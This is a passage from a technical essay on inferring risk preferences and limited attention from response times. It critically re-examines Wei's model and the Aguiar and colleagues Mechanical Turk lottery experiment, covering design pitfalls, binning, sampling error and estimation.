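Preference stability holds exactly when response times have the same distribution for every preference order. For example, if half the population is cautious and half is bold, and cautious people make up half of those who finish at each moment, then both groups have the same distribution of response times.

But a satisficer's tastes affect when they stop. In the earlier example, cautious people finished sooner than bold people because they found more of the lotteries acceptable. Preference stability therefore fails, even though each person's tastes stay the same.

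The time monotonicity assumption can hold for satisficers if tastes affect which lotteries people accept but not how long they take to find an acceptable one. Suppose cautious people accept only A and B, bold people accept only D and E, and all search orders are equally likely. Response times then have the same distribution in both groups, because each group accepts two lotteries. But if A and B are at the top of the screen and people read downwards, cautious people will finish sooner.

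If preference stability fails, a researcher can mistake a difference in tastes for a difference in attention. In the two-lottery example, slower people may choose the safe lottery less often because fewer of them prefer it rather than because more of them noticed the risky one.

Kashaev and Aguiar have a better case for stability across menus, because experimenters can assign menus at random. With random assignment, cautious and bold people face the same menus on average, so stability holds even for satisficers, whose tastes affect what they consider but not which menu they receive. Kashaev and Aguiar warn that stability may fail in survey data, where people's incomes determine what they can afford and may also be related to their tastes. Response times are more like incomes, since nobody assigns them at random.

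Some slow people may not have a stable preference order. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports that subjects who took longer on average also chose less consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.41 between average response time and a measure of inconsistency. Its possible explanations include that slower people are more prone to second thoughts, which lead them to reverse earlier choices, and that they had neither stable preferences nor a clear rule for deciding, so the extra time did not help. If the second explanation is right, the slowest people do not have the fixed rankings that Wei's model assumes. The correlation does not show that fast and slow people with stable rankings have different tastes. But if slower subjects had simply considered more of each menu, one might have expected them to choose more consistently.

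Preference stability is most plausible when people's tastes have little to do with how fast they choose, for example because people differ mainly in how much time they have to spare. It holds automatically if everyone ranks the options the same way. Researchers can make this likely by offering options such as different sums of money, which almost everyone would rank alike, but they then learn nothing about differences in attitudes to risk.

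## Designing the experiment and recording the times

Wei tried out his assumptions on data that Aguiar and colleagues had collected to compare choices across menus. They used the times mainly to confirm that their harder tasks took more effort. Their design makes the times easier to interpret in some ways and harder in others.

### Five lotteries and a sure 12 tokens

In their 2019 working paper, Aguiar and colleagues describe an experiment they ran in August and September 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The participants all lived in the United States and chose among the options below. The last two columns give the sure payment that a person with the stated σ would find exactly as good as each option.

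| Option | Payments in tokens | Average | Worth if σ = 0.5 | Worth if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 50 (50%), 0 (50%) | 25.0 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| Lottery 2 | 30 (50%), 10 (50%) | 20.0 | 18.7 | 18.0 |
| Lottery 3 | 50, 30, 10 or 0 (25% each) | 22.5 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Lottery 4 | 50 (25%), 48 (20%), 14 (15%), 0 (40%) | 24.1 | 13.8 | 4.8 |
| Lottery 5 | 48 (20%), 30 (25%), 14 (15%), 10 (25%), 0 (15%) | 21.6 | 16.9 | 11.6 |
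| Default | 12 for sure | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Each token was worth 4 cents. The experimenters paid each person 25 cents for taking part, plus whatever they earned in one task picked at random. The average payment was $1.09 for a session of just over four minutes.

Every menu contained the default and at least one lottery. Of the 2,135 participants, 171 saw all five lotteries on one menu, 757 saw four on one menu and the fifth on another, and 1,207 saw three on one menu and two on another. No lottery appeared on both of a person's menus, so people could not use what they had learned from one menu to save effort on the other.

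Each person chose from each menu three times. The first time, at high inspection cost, they had to work out every lottery prize from a sum of five numbers, so that 30 tokens might appear as 47 − 12 + 25 − 41 + 11. The second time, the sums had three numbers, and the third time, each prize was shown as a single number. The probabilities and the 12 tokens were always visible. The three rounds on 4,099 menus produced 12,297 choices.

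| | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time with one lottery, from a fitted line | 6 seconds | 14 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time with five lotteries, from a fitted line | 17 seconds | 38 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Share taking the 12 tokens, all menus | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Share taking the 12 tokens, five lotteries | 9% | 18% | 19% |
| Estimated share considering all five lotteries | 91% | 62% | 21% |

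A task took 23 seconds on average. An extra lottery added about 3 seconds at low cost and 9 at high cost. But menu size and cost together explain only about a tenth of the variation in times. The rest includes the effects of interruptions and reading speed, as well as the differences in how much people read, which Wei's method relies on.

People chose the 12 tokens 16 percentage points more often at high cost than at low cost. The same people faced the same lotteries at both cost levels, so fixed preferences and full consideration can't easily explain the increase.

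### Logit attention and the tests

To explain choices like these, Aguiar and colleagues turned to *logit attention*, a model by Brady and Rehbeck. It gives a weight, η, to every possible consideration set, including the empty one. The probability of considering exactly the set D on menu A is then

η(D) / the sum of η(C) over every set C that lies inside A.

Suppose the weights are 2 for noticing nothing, 2 for noticing only the safe lottery, 1 for noticing only the risky one and 5 for noticing both. With both lotteries on the menu, 70% of people notice the safe one. If the experimenter removes the risky lottery, only the first two weights remain, and the share who notice the safe one drops to 50%. The presence of one lottery can therefore make people more likely to notice another, which cannot happen in Manzini and Mariotti's model.

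The default lets a researcher recover the weights if people take it only when they notice no lottery. In this example, 20% take the default when both lotteries are on the menu, 50% when only the safe one is and 67% when only the risky one is. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, noticing nothing has a weight of 0.2. On the menu with only the safe lottery, the total weight must be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for noticing only the safe lottery. The same calculation gives 0.1 for noticing only the risky lottery, and the remaining 0.5 is the weight for noticing both.

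Aguiar and colleagues tested this model against full consideration with any mix of preference orders. When they tested each difficulty level separately, they could not reject full consideration at the 5% level (p = 0.53, 0.09 and 0.90 from low to high difficulty). They rejected it when they pooled the levels (p = 0.004) and when they required one mix of preferences to explain all three (p < 0.002). They could not reject logit attention in any of these tests. With only one difficulty level, they might have missed limited consideration, although they did reject full consideration at every level once they also required people to follow expected utility theory. In the version published in 2023, they again reject full consideration but not logit attention.

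Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. In simulations of about 4,000 choices, roughly the number at each cost, a quarter of the population followed a rule that logit attention cannot accommodate, yet the test rejected logit attention at the 5% level less than half the time.

The estimates of what people considered also fit the raw choices poorly. In the model, anyone who takes the 12 tokens has considered no lottery. On the full menu at low cost, 9% of people took the tokens, but the estimated shares are 0.01% for people who considered no lottery and under 4% for people who missed their favourite. The gap may arise because the estimation combines choices from all the menus and then adjusts the results until they form valid probabilities. The fall in consideration as costs rise is more credible than the exact percentages.

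### What a choice of the default means

Some people may have taken the 12 tokens because they preferred them. Under constant relative risk aversion, anyone with a σ above about 0.51 would prefer 12 tokens to lottery 1, and someone with a σ of 0.75 would prefer them to every lottery except lottery 2. When the menu had only one lottery and required no arithmetic, 32% of people still took the 12 tokens, and it seems unlikely that all of them had overlooked the lottery. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that a future experiment could use a default that is clearly worse than every lottery, whatever a person's attitude to risk, and a default of zero tokens would meet that condition.

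The software also selected the 12 tokens by default, so a person who just pressed "next" received them. An instant choice might therefore come from someone who skipped the task or from someone who was happy with a sure payment. Choosing the default took one click and choosing a lottery took two, which makes default choices slightly faster even among people who read the same amount.

Slow choices of the default are also hard to interpret. Someone might struggle with the sums for 40 seconds, give up and press "next". If many people do this, the slower group contains more people who considered no lottery, and time monotonicity fails. An experimenter who cared mainly about response times could preselect no option and add a separate button for skipping the task.

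### Pooling costs can reverse the pattern

High inspection costs made people slower and, by the model's estimates, led them to consider less. Within each cost, the slower people may still have considered more. Suppose that equal numbers of people face the full menu at low and high cost, and that they divide as follows:

| | Response time | Considered all five lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost, faster half | 10 seconds | 85% |
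| Low cost, slower half | 20 seconds | 95% |
| High cost, faster half | 40 seconds | 10% |
| High cost, slower half | 60 seconds | 30% |

Slower people consider more at each cost. But a researcher who pools the two costs and splits the choices at 30 seconds will find full consideration in 90% of the faster half and 20% of the slower half.

Time monotonicity must then fail in the pooled data. In the slower half, 80% of people miss at least one of the five lotteries, so at least 16% must miss the same one. In the faster half, at most 10% miss any given lottery. Accumulated attention on the other four therefore rises with response time. The slower half would probably also take the 12 tokens more often, and a researcher who trusted time monotonicity might conclude that the 12 tokens were better than they are.

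The remedy is to compare fast and slow choices only within the same menu and the same cost. Pooling menus of different sizes causes a similar problem, because larger menus take longer to read and contain more options that subjects can overlook.

Practice makes the times harder to interpret, even among choices made at the same cost. Costs always fell from the first round to the third, so people had already chosen from a menu twice when they saw its low-cost version. The instructions did not mention that the menu stayed the same, but people could notice. Someone who worked out lottery 2 in the first round might recognise it in the third and choose it within three seconds. Only the first round on a person's first menu is free of this problem, and that round was always at high cost. Giving each person the costs in random order would have separated the effect of difficulty from the effect of practice.

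### The order and layout of the lotteries

The 12 tokens always came first on the screen, and the lotteries followed in random order. If everyone considers the whole menu, the position of a lottery should not affect how often people choose it. Aguiar and colleagues found that people chose a lottery 8 to 12 percentage points more often when it came straight after the 12 tokens.

That figure probably overstates the effect. Their calculation includes every choice, even those from menus that did not offer the lottery. A lottery in first place is always available, so part of the gap would appear even if nobody cared about order. Comparing the low-cost condition, which had easier sums, with the high-cost condition is more convincing because both used the same menus. The advantage of first place was 5 points larger at high cost for lottery 2 and 4 points larger for lottery 3, although people chose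 both lotteries less often overall. This is what one would expect if harder sums made more people stop near the top.

Random order becomes more useful when the researcher also has response times. Suppose people read down the screen, stop after a number of lotteries they fixed in advance and take the best. Because the order is random, their favourite among the first k lotteries is equally likely to be in any of the k positions, whatever their tastes. The share choosing the first lottery is therefore 100% among people who read one, 50% among those who read two, 33% among those who read three, and down to 20% among those who read five. By contrast, satisficers who read down the screen and stop before the end always choose the last lottery they read. If the experimenter has saved the order in which each person saw the lotteries, a table of positions chosen may therefore distinguish two rules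 that can look the same in a table of lotteries chosen.

But random order can also make time monotonicity fail, because satisficers may search in different orders, which a fixed list prevents. Analysing each order separately would solve this, but five lotteries have 120 possible orders and only 171 people saw the full menu. Five orders, each with a different lottery at the top, would be a reasonable compromise.

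Showing the lotteries in stages yields several response times instead of one for the whole menu, but it may also change what people choose. In *Does the Procedure Matter?* (Lin, 2021), 155 people at the University of York chose among 24 lotteries in seven different ways. One version showed all 24 on a single screen. In the others, people went through pages of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12 lotteries, put their favourite from each page on a wish list and then chose from the list. With smaller pages, choices were noisier and people seemed less risk averse on average.

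With two lotteries per page, each person made 13 decisions, and an experimenter could time each one. The pages also limit which lotteries a person can have considered, since nobody on the third page has seen the fourth. But time monotonicity concerns stopping early, and Lin's participants couldn't do that because they had to go through all of the pages. If people could leave after any page, a researcher could see how far they got.

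Lin also made people wait at least five seconds before confirming a choice, to discourage random picks. Someone who decides after one second and someone who decides after four may then have the same recorded time, so a minimum wait hides differences among the people most likely to have skipped part of the menu.

### What the recorded time includes

The recorded time covers loading the page, reading, doing sums, deciding, moving the mouse and clicking. The extra steps would not matter if they took everyone equally long, because time monotonicity depends only on who was slower than whom. But they take some people longer than others, so an experimenter might use an easy task to measure each person's usual speed. The data on the 757 people who faced one menu of four lotteries and another with a single lottery come close to providing this measure. A researcher could divide each person's time on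 the larger menu by their time on the smaller one at the same cost, then group people by the result. This would correct for slow reading and clicking, but not for people skipping one of the tasks.

It would not correct for distraction either. People working online may answer the door or switch to another window, and an experimenter who doesn't track their eyes or mouse cannot easily tell this apart from careful reading. A single ten-minute break adds 6 seconds to a person's average time over 100 tasks. Sorting people into fast and slow groups reduces the effect, because a ten-minute break then counts the same as a two-minute one. But the interrupted people still end up in the slow group, which is supposed to contain those who considered the most.

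Aguiar and colleagues kept all 12,297 choices when they analysed response times. It is reasonable to drop some very long times, but the cut-off should differ by menu and cost, and the researcher should set it before looking at what people chose. For the full menu at high cost, the average time was about 58 seconds, so a one-minute limit would remove many people who had worked through every sum. At low cost, where the average was 17 seconds, the same limit would remove mainly people who had stopped paying attention.

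The 513 choices from the full menu came from only 171 people, so they may not be independent. If each person chose the same option all three times, the data would be no more informative than 171 choices, and the true standard errors would be 1.7 times as large as those calculated by assuming 513 independent choices. A researcher can allow for this by treating the person, rather than the choice, as the unit of sampling.

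In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) gave people the same pairs of lotteries several times and found that their choices kept varying in a way that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain. The variation was related to conflicts between eye-catching features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of the most extreme payments. If someone picks lottery 2 quickly in one round and lottery 5 slowly in another, they may have considered more lotteries in the slower round, or they may have been torn between the two.

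### Choosing the time bins

Two people rarely take exactly the same time, so a researcher has to group response times into bins before calculating choice frequencies. Bins with equal numbers of people usually work better than bins of equal length, because the last equal-length bins would contain only a few very slow people.

Wide bins can hide a violation of time monotonicity or preference stability, but they cannot create one. If both assumptions hold at every response time, they also hold between bins, because everyone in an earlier bin was faster than everyone in a later one. In the earlier example, 10% of the fastest third chose the risky lottery, compared with 50% of the middle third and 10% of the slowest third, which contradicted the two assumptions. If the researcher uses halves instead, and the middle third's risky choices split evenly between them, the share is 23% in both halves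 and the contradiction disappears.

Narrow bins contain too few people for reliable comparisons. At a single cost, splitting the 171 people with the full menu into thirds leaves 57 in each bin. If a lottery's true share is 20%, the standard error of its estimated share in each bin is about 5 points, and the shares in two bins must differ by about 15 points before a researcher can be reasonably confident that the difference is real. If the researcher tries several sets of boundaries and reports the one with the most striking result, even a 15-point difference is not enough.

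Aguiar and colleagues planned for about 30 people per option on each menu. This suited their comparison of 31 menus, but it leaves few people in each group when participants are divided by speed. If all 2,135 participants had faced the full menu, each third by speed would have contained about 710 people, and the standard error would have been 1.5 points.

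## Testing the assumption when everyone shares one ranking

The simplest test of time monotonicity assumes that everyone ranks the options the same way, so any difference between the choices of faster and slower people must come from attention.

In the first two-lottery example, 90% of the faster half and 50% of the slower half chose the safe lottery. If everyone preferred the safe lottery, those who chose the risky one must have considered only that lottery. Their share rises from 10% in the faster half to 50% in the slower half, which violates time monotonicity. So if everyone shares one ranking, it must put the risky lottery first.

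### The lower-set condition

Wei extends this reasoning to larger menus with the idea of a *lower set*, which contains all the options ranked below a given option. If everyone ranks a above b and b above c, the lower sets are {b, c} and {c}. Wei's main result is that a shared order is compatible with the data exactly when the total share of choices in each of its lower sets never rises with response time. In symbols, for every lower set L and any response times t < t′,

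the sum of π(a | t′) over every a in L ≤ the sum of π(a | t) over every a in L.

Every option outside a lower set ranks above every option in it, so someone who chooses from the set cannot have considered anything outside it. Conversely, someone who considered nothing outside the set must choose from it. The share of choices in a lower set therefore equals accumulated attention on that set. Under time monotonicity, this attention cannot rise, so the condition must hold.

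The other direction takes more work. Given an order that meets the condition, one has to find an attention rule that satisfies time monotonicity and produces the observed choices. Suppose the order is again a, b, c, and people choose as follows:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster half | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Slower half | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The share choosing c falls from 50% to 20%, and the share choosing b or c falls from 80% to 60%, so the order passes the test. If each person considered the option they chose and everything ranked below it, then people who chose c considered only c, those who chose b considered b and c, and those who chose a considered all three. Each person then chose the best option they considered, as the model requires.

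Accumulated attention on {c} and on {b, c} falls, because it equals the shares just calculated. Time monotonicity also applies to parts of the menu that are not lower sets, such as {a, c}. The only consideration set within {a, c} is {c}, so accumulated attention on {a, c} also falls from 50% to 20%. On {a}, {b} and {a, b} it is always zero, because everyone considered c.

The same argument works for any number of options. The consideration sets are nested, so accumulated attention on any part of the menu equals the share of choices in the largest lower set that fits inside it, or zero if none does. Wei uses this attention rule in the proof but does not check the parts of the menu that are not lower sets. *A Random Attention Model* uses the same construction to compare choices across menus.

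The construction shows only that this search order cannot be ruled out. It may be that nobody searched this way. It would be odd, for instance, if everyone noticed the worst option.

### Rejecting orders one by one

Wei turns the condition into a procedure that works down from the top of the ranking. If an option ranks first, all the others form a lower set, so their total share must never rise and the first option's share must never fall. The researcher rules out first place for any option whose share ever falls. For each remaining candidate, she tries every possible second option and checks that the total share of the options below both never rises, then continues in the same way to the bottom. The last option's share must never rise, but a middle option's share may rise, fall or do both in turn.

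This procedure often leaves many possible orders. In the earlier example with lotteries A to E, people who read a set number of lotteries in random order choose A more often the more they read. B's share rises from 20% to 30% and later falls to zero. A is the only lottery whose share never falls, so it must rank first. B cannot be last, because its share rises at the start, and B and C cannot be the bottom two, because their combined share rises from 40% to 50%. Every other order with A first passes, which leaves 16 of the original 120. The second-best lottery could be any of the other four, even though the shares are exact and people follow the model exactly.

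*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the same situation for models that compare menus. In those models, the data identify the set of all preference orders that are consistent with the choices under at least one permitted attention rule. A researcher can still conclude that people prefer one option to another if every order in the set ranks it higher.

Wei illustrates the procedure with three options, a, b and c, which people rank in that order. The faster people consider b and c, so they all choose b. The slower people consider all three and choose a. A researcher who sees only the choices can test the six possible orders:

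| Order | Lower sets and their shares, faster → slower | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | {b, c}: 100% → 0%; {c}: 0% → 0% | Passes |
| a, c, b | {b, c}: 100% → 0%; {b}: 100% → 0% | Passes |
| c, a, b | {a, b}: 100% → 100%; {b}: 100% → 0% | Passes |
| c, b, a | {a, b}: 100% → 100%; {a}: 0% → 100% | Rejected |
| b, a, c | {a, c}: 0% → 100%; {c}: 0% → 0% | Rejected |
| b, c, a | {a, c}: 0% → 100%; {a}: 0% → 100% | Rejected |

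Three orders pass, and all of them rank a above b. Wei keeps only the one that ranks c last, because nobody ever chose c. But perhaps nobody noticed c. Even if c is the best option, the faster people may have considered only b and the slower people only a and b, which satisfies time monotonicity and gives the same choices.

Ruling out the other two orders requires further assumptions about who noticed c. If at least one person noticed c, it cannot rank first, because that person would have chosen it. It could still rank second, because it might be that only slower people noticed it, and they preferred a. Ruling that out requires assuming that at least one of the *faster* people noticed c and still chose b. This is true in Wei's example, but the researcher does not observe what people noticed.

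### Recovering the counts behind Wei's time bins

Wei groups choices from the full menu of five lotteries and a sure 12 tokens into six bins by response time. The first contains choices recorded as taking zero seconds. He reports only the share choosing each option, but to enough decimal places to recover the counts. In the fourth bin, for example, the share choosing lottery 2 is 0.459184, which is 45/98. For the last five bins, the smallest numbers of choices that fit all the shares are 98, 98, 98, 96 and 100.

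| Time bin | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2 | Lottery 3 | Lottery 4 | Lottery 5 | 12 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all | 23 (inferred) |
| 1 (fastest of the rest) | 14 (14%) | 20 (20%) | 14 (14%) | 17 (17%) | 11 (11%) | 22 (22%) | 98 |
| 2 | 15 (15%) | 32 (33%) | 20 (20%) | 13 (13%) | 10 (10%) | 8 (8%) | 98 |
| 3 | 14 (14%) | 45 (46%) | 12 (12%) | 5 (5%) | 11 (11%) | 11 (11%) | 98 |
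| 4 | 20 (21%) | 38 (40%) | 11 (11%) | 2 (2%) | 20 (21%) | 5 (5%) | 96 |
| 5 (slowest) | 14 (14%) | 31 (31%) | 17 (17%) | 11 (11%) | 17 (17%) | 10 (10%) | 100 |

Wei reports using 171 observations, but the last five bins contain 490 choices. The 171 is probably the number of people, who made 513 choices from the full menu across the three inspection costs. That leaves 23 choices for the zero-second bin.

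This is an inference, but the choices of the 12 tokens support it. A regression by Aguiar and colleagues implies that people took the tokens from the full menu 78 times (15 at low cost, 31 at medium and 32 at high). The last five bins contain 56 such choices, and the 23 instant ones bring the total to 79. The difference of one is unexplained, but 171 choices could not have produced these numbers.

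The bin sizes are also a little odd. Wei says he formed the last five bins by K-means clustering, which groups similar response times. Most response times are usually short and a few are very long, so this method tends to produce bins of very different sizes. His bins are almost exactly equal fifths. Equal bins suit the test well enough, but anyone repeating the analysis from his description might get different ones.

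If the inference about the 513 choices is right, the bins also pool the three costs, so time monotonicity may fail within a bin even if it holds at each cost.

### What the raw shares imply

The top-ranked option's share must never fall, but every option's share falls at some point. Between the last two bins, the share falls from 21% to 14% for lottery 1, from 40% to 31% for lottery 2, and from 21% to 17% for lottery 5. It falls from 20% to 12% for lottery 3 between bins 2 and 3, from 17% to 2% for lottery 4 over the first four bins, and from 22% to 8% for the 12 tokens between the first two bins. Taken at face value, these shares reject all 720 possible rankings.

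No option can rank last either, because every option's share rises at some point. The 12 tokens come closest, but their share rises from 8% to 11% between bins 2 and 3 and from 5% to 10% between bins 4 and 5.

These rejections do not depend on the zero-second bin, but that bin alone would imply that the 12 tokens rank last. Everyone in it took the tokens, so the share of any lower set without them would start at zero and could never rise. People later chose every lottery, so every lower set must include the tokens. Wei interprets the instant choices as coming from people who had considered only the tokens. But the software had preselected the tokens, so these people may have been skipping the task. Their 23 clicks are weak evidence that everyone likes the 12 tokens least.

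### Allowing for sampling error

Observed shares differ from the true ones by chance, so a small rise in a lower set does not show that the order is wrong. Aguiar and colleagues tested how often chance creates such patterns in their own comparison of menus by simulating people who considered every option and chose by personal rankings. For such people, adding a lottery to a menu never makes the default more likely to be chosen. Yet with 500 choices and 50 rankings in the population, all 1,000 simulated samples contained a larger menu from which people took the default more often than from a smaller one. With 15,000 choices and 200 rankings, this still happened in three-quarters of the samples.

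Among Wei's bins, the most striking evidence against putting lottery 2 first is its fall from 45 of 98 choices in bin 3 to 31 of 100 in bin 5. The difference is 14.9 percentage points. If all the choices were independent, its standard error would be

√(0.459 × 0.541 / 98 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) = 0.068,

or 6.8 points, so the fall is about 2.2 standard errors. For two bins picked in advance, a fall at least this large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time if the true shares were equal.

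But nobody picked these two bins in advance. They stand out among the ten possible pairs because the fall between them is so large. If lottery 2's true share were the same in all five bins, there would still be roughly a 10% chance of finding a fall of 2.2 standard errors or more in at least one pair. A researcher who also looks through the other options and all their combinations has many more chances to find something striking.

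The choices are not independent either, since the same 171 people probably made them all. Repeated choices by one person within a bin make the true standard error larger. But if someone chooses lottery 2 once in bin 3 and once in bin 5, their preference for it raises both shares and largely cancels out of the difference, which makes the error smaller. Resampling people rather than single choices accounts for both effects.

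### A test of the whole ranking

Even strong evidence that lottery 2 does not rank first would leave 600 possible orders. *A Random Attention Model* warns that checking an order step by step becomes a problem of sequential multiple testing when the researcher has only estimated shares, so it tests each order as a whole. Its test compares menus but can be adapted to compare time bins.

An order of six options has five lower sets, so ten pairs of bins give 50 comparisons. The researcher calculates how much the share of each lower set rises from the earlier bin to the later one, divides each rise by its standard error and keeps the largest result. She then simulates how large this number would be if the order were correct and only chance made the shares rise. If the actual number exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, she rejects the order. The simulation accounts for shares that fell by a wide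 margin, since chance is unlikely to turn a large fall into a rise.

She repeats the test for all 720 orders. The orders it does not reject form a confidence set, which contains the true order in at least 95% of large samples. If the test rejects every order, she rejects the assumption that everyone shares one ranking and satisfies time monotonicity. She does not need to correct for testing 720 orders. If the assumption holds, the set can be empty only when the test rejects the true order, which happens in at most 5% of large samples.

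Wei's data would probably not lead to such a rejection. One order that fits them fairly well ranks lottery 5 first, then 3, 2, 4, 1 and the 12 tokens. The largest violation of this order is that the share taking the tokens rises from 5% in bin 4 to 10% in bin 5. If choices are independent, this rise is only about 1.3 standard errors. The usual cutoff is 1.64 for a single comparison planned in advance, and higher for the largest of 50 comparisons. The test would therefore not reject this order unless the true standard errors are much smaller than these simple ones.

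It is a strange order, though, because it ranks lottery 3 above both lottery 1 and lottery 2. Lottery 3 gives the same chances of each prize as tossing a coin to decide between those two, so anyone who follows expected utility theory must rank it between them. A more conventional candidate is 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and then the tokens, which by Wei's calculations is the ranking of someone with a σ between about 0.28 and 0.30. Its largest violation is between bins 4 and 5, where the share choosing lottery 1, 3 or 4 or the tokens rises from 40% to 52%. That rise is about 1.8 standard errors, which is unremarkable among 50 comparisons.

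Testing each cost separately would avoid pooling but leave only about 34 choices in each of five bins. For an option chosen about 40% of the time, the standard error of the difference between two bins would be about 12 percentage points, so the test could reliably detect only very large violations.

There is another reason to doubt a shared ranking. Both surviving orders put lottery 5 first. If everyone likes lottery 5 best, everyone who notices it chooses it, so the share choosing it is also the share who noticed it. That share is at most 21% in any bin and averages 13% over all 513 choices. The logit attention estimates of Aguiar and colleagues put the share who considered all five lotteries at 21% even at high cost, and at 91% at low cost. These estimates are imprecise, but the gap is very large. It is hard to believe that most people missed their favorite lottery even when they had no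 sums to do. More probably, many saw it and preferred another.

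## Estimating preferences when people differ

If some people like lottery 2 best and others like lottery 5 best, no single ranking can explain their choices, no matter how their attention changes. Wei therefore returns to the general form of his model, in which both rankings and attention may differ between people, and estimates the share of people who hold each ranking.

### The equation with two lotteries

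Wei writes the model compactly as

U × A × P = Π.

Π holds the share choosing each option in each time bin. U holds the probability of each consideration set, for each ranking and bin. A is a table of ones and zeros showing which option a person with a given ranking picks from a given set. P holds the share of people with each ranking. The researcher observes Π and can write down A, but has to estimate U and P.

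In the first two-lottery example, 10% of the faster half chose the risky lottery and 50% of the slower half did. One way to produce these figures is to suppose that half of all people prefer each lottery and that their attention is as follows:

| Prefers | Considered | Chooses | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Only risky | Risky | 0% | 0% |
| Risky | Only safe | Safe | 80% | 0% |
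| Risky | Both | Risky | 20% | 100% |
| Safe | Only risky | Risky | 0% | 0% |
| Safe | Only safe | Safe | 30% | 0% |
| Safe | Both | Safe | 70% | 100% |

The last two columns are U, the "Chooses" column is A, and the 50–50 split is P. Half the population prefers the risky lottery. Among these people, 20% of the faster ones and all of the slower ones choose it, so the overall shares choosing it are 10% and 50%, as observed.

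If the researcher knew U, finding P would be easy. Let p be the share of people who prefer the risky lottery. If 20% of the faster people and all of the slower people who prefer it had noticed it, the table would require 0.2 × p = 0.1 and 1 × p = 0.5, so p would be 0.5. If those rates were instead 10% and 50%, p would be 1. Both answers fit the table perfectly and obey time monotonicity.

### What two lotteries can rule out

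With two options, a and b, it is easy to derive which choices Wei's model could reject, though he does not do so. As before, time monotonicity means that people become no less likely to choose their preferred option as response time increases. Any rise in a's share must therefore come from people who prefer a, and any fall from people who prefer b.

Suppose a's share in the fastest bin is s. Later rises in that share can come only from the 1 − s who did not choose a in that bin, and falls only from the s who did. Each bin contains different people, but preference stability gives every bin the same mix of tastes, so we can treat each group as if it had the same members in every bin. Over all later bins, the rises can therefore total at most 1 − s and the falls at most s. Any sequence of shares within both limits fits the model.

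Shares of 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 pass, although no shared ranking could produce them. The only rise is 0.3, below the limit of 0.4, and the falls total 0.6, exactly at the limit. These two groups produce the shares:

| Share choosing a | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40% who prefer a | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| The 60% who prefer b | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 70% | 30% |

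Anyone who chooses the option they like less has considered only that option, and everyone else has considered both. In the fastest bin, everyone has considered only the option they like less. A real population like this is hard to imagine, but the model allows it because it lets attention depend on tastes in any way. A fifth bin with a share of 0.25 would break the limit on falls.

The same reasoning bounds the share of people who prefer a. That share must be at least the total of the rises and at most 1 minus the total of the falls, so it is between 30% and 40% for the sequence above. In the earlier example, where the risky lottery's share rises from 10% to 50%, at least 40% of people must prefer it, and possibly everyone does. Without response times, the researcher would know only that the average share was 30%, which fits any split of tastes.

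The bounds are narrowest when the shares rise and fall most, but chance also makes shares rise and fall. Suppose half of all people choose a at every response time, and a researcher divides 500 people into five equal bins. Random variation alone will produce rises totaling about 11 percentage points and falls of about the same size, so she would wrongly exclude shares below 11% and above 89%. With 20 bins of 25 people, the rises would total about 107 points, above the limit of 50, and she would reject a true model. She needs a test that allows for sampling error.

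### Simulating attention

With six options, Wei found it too hard to search over attention and tastes together, so he simulated the attention. He assumed that everyone always considers the 12 tokens and ranks them last, and that people in the zero-second bin considered nothing else. Starting from that bin, the hit-and-run method shifts attention between consideration sets in a random direction and by a random amount, using only shifts that keep every probability between 0 and 1 and never raise accumulated attention. The result is the attention rule for the next bin. The program repeats this step through the slowest bin, then repeats the whole process for each ranking.

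For each simulated rule, Wei finds the mix of rankings that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the predicted and real choice shares. In the two-lottery example, a simulated rule might be that, among people who prefer the risky lottery, 20% of the faster ones and 80% of the slower ones notice it and everyone else chooses the safe one. No mix matches the real shares exactly under this rule. The best fit is p = 0.62, which predicts that 12.4% of the faster people and 49.4% of the slower people choose the risky lottery. Wei keeps the rule with the smallest distance and reports its mix. If several rules fit equally well, the answer depends on which ones the program happened to draw.

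Many distributions of preferences could fit the observed choices equally well. Each of the five lotteries may or may not be in a person's consideration set, which gives 32 possible sets. Their probabilities add up to 1, so 31 are free. With six rankings and five bins after the zero-second bin, there are 6 × 5 × 31 = 930 free attention probabilities. The observed choices supply only 25 free frequencies, five in each bin. Time monotonicity limits how the probabilities can change but does not reduce their number. Wei acknowledges that his method does not single out one distribution of preferences.

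He checks whether simulation can find a good fit, using an artificial population with three options and three bins. The closest of 10 simulated rules came within a distance of 0.05 of the true choice shares in 45% of trials, and the closest of 10,000 did so in 99%. This suggests that simulation can reproduce choices, but the check does not measure whether the estimated tastes were right. The artificial problem also had only 108 free attention probabilities.

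### What he found

Wei kept the number of rankings manageable by allowing only the six that arise under constant relative risk aversion when σ lies between −1 and 1. The table compares his estimates with those of Aguiar and colleagues, who used logit attention and choices from all the menus.

| Lotteries, best to worst | Range of σ | Estimate from response times | Estimate from menus |
|---|---|---|---|
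| 1, 4, 3, 5, 2 | −1 to 0.229 | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 | 0.229 to 0.261 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 4, 5, 1, 3, 2 | 0.261 to 0.273 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.273 to 0.283 | 23.0% | 4.9% |
| 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.283 to 0.300 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 | 0.300 to 1 | 46.8% | 49.9% |

The estimates from response times and from menus agree closely on the largest groups. They differ about lottery 5, which 23% of people like best according to the response times and about 10% according to the menus. Wei suggests that people avoid looking at lottery 5 because it is the most complicated, even though many would like it, and that response times reveal this preference.

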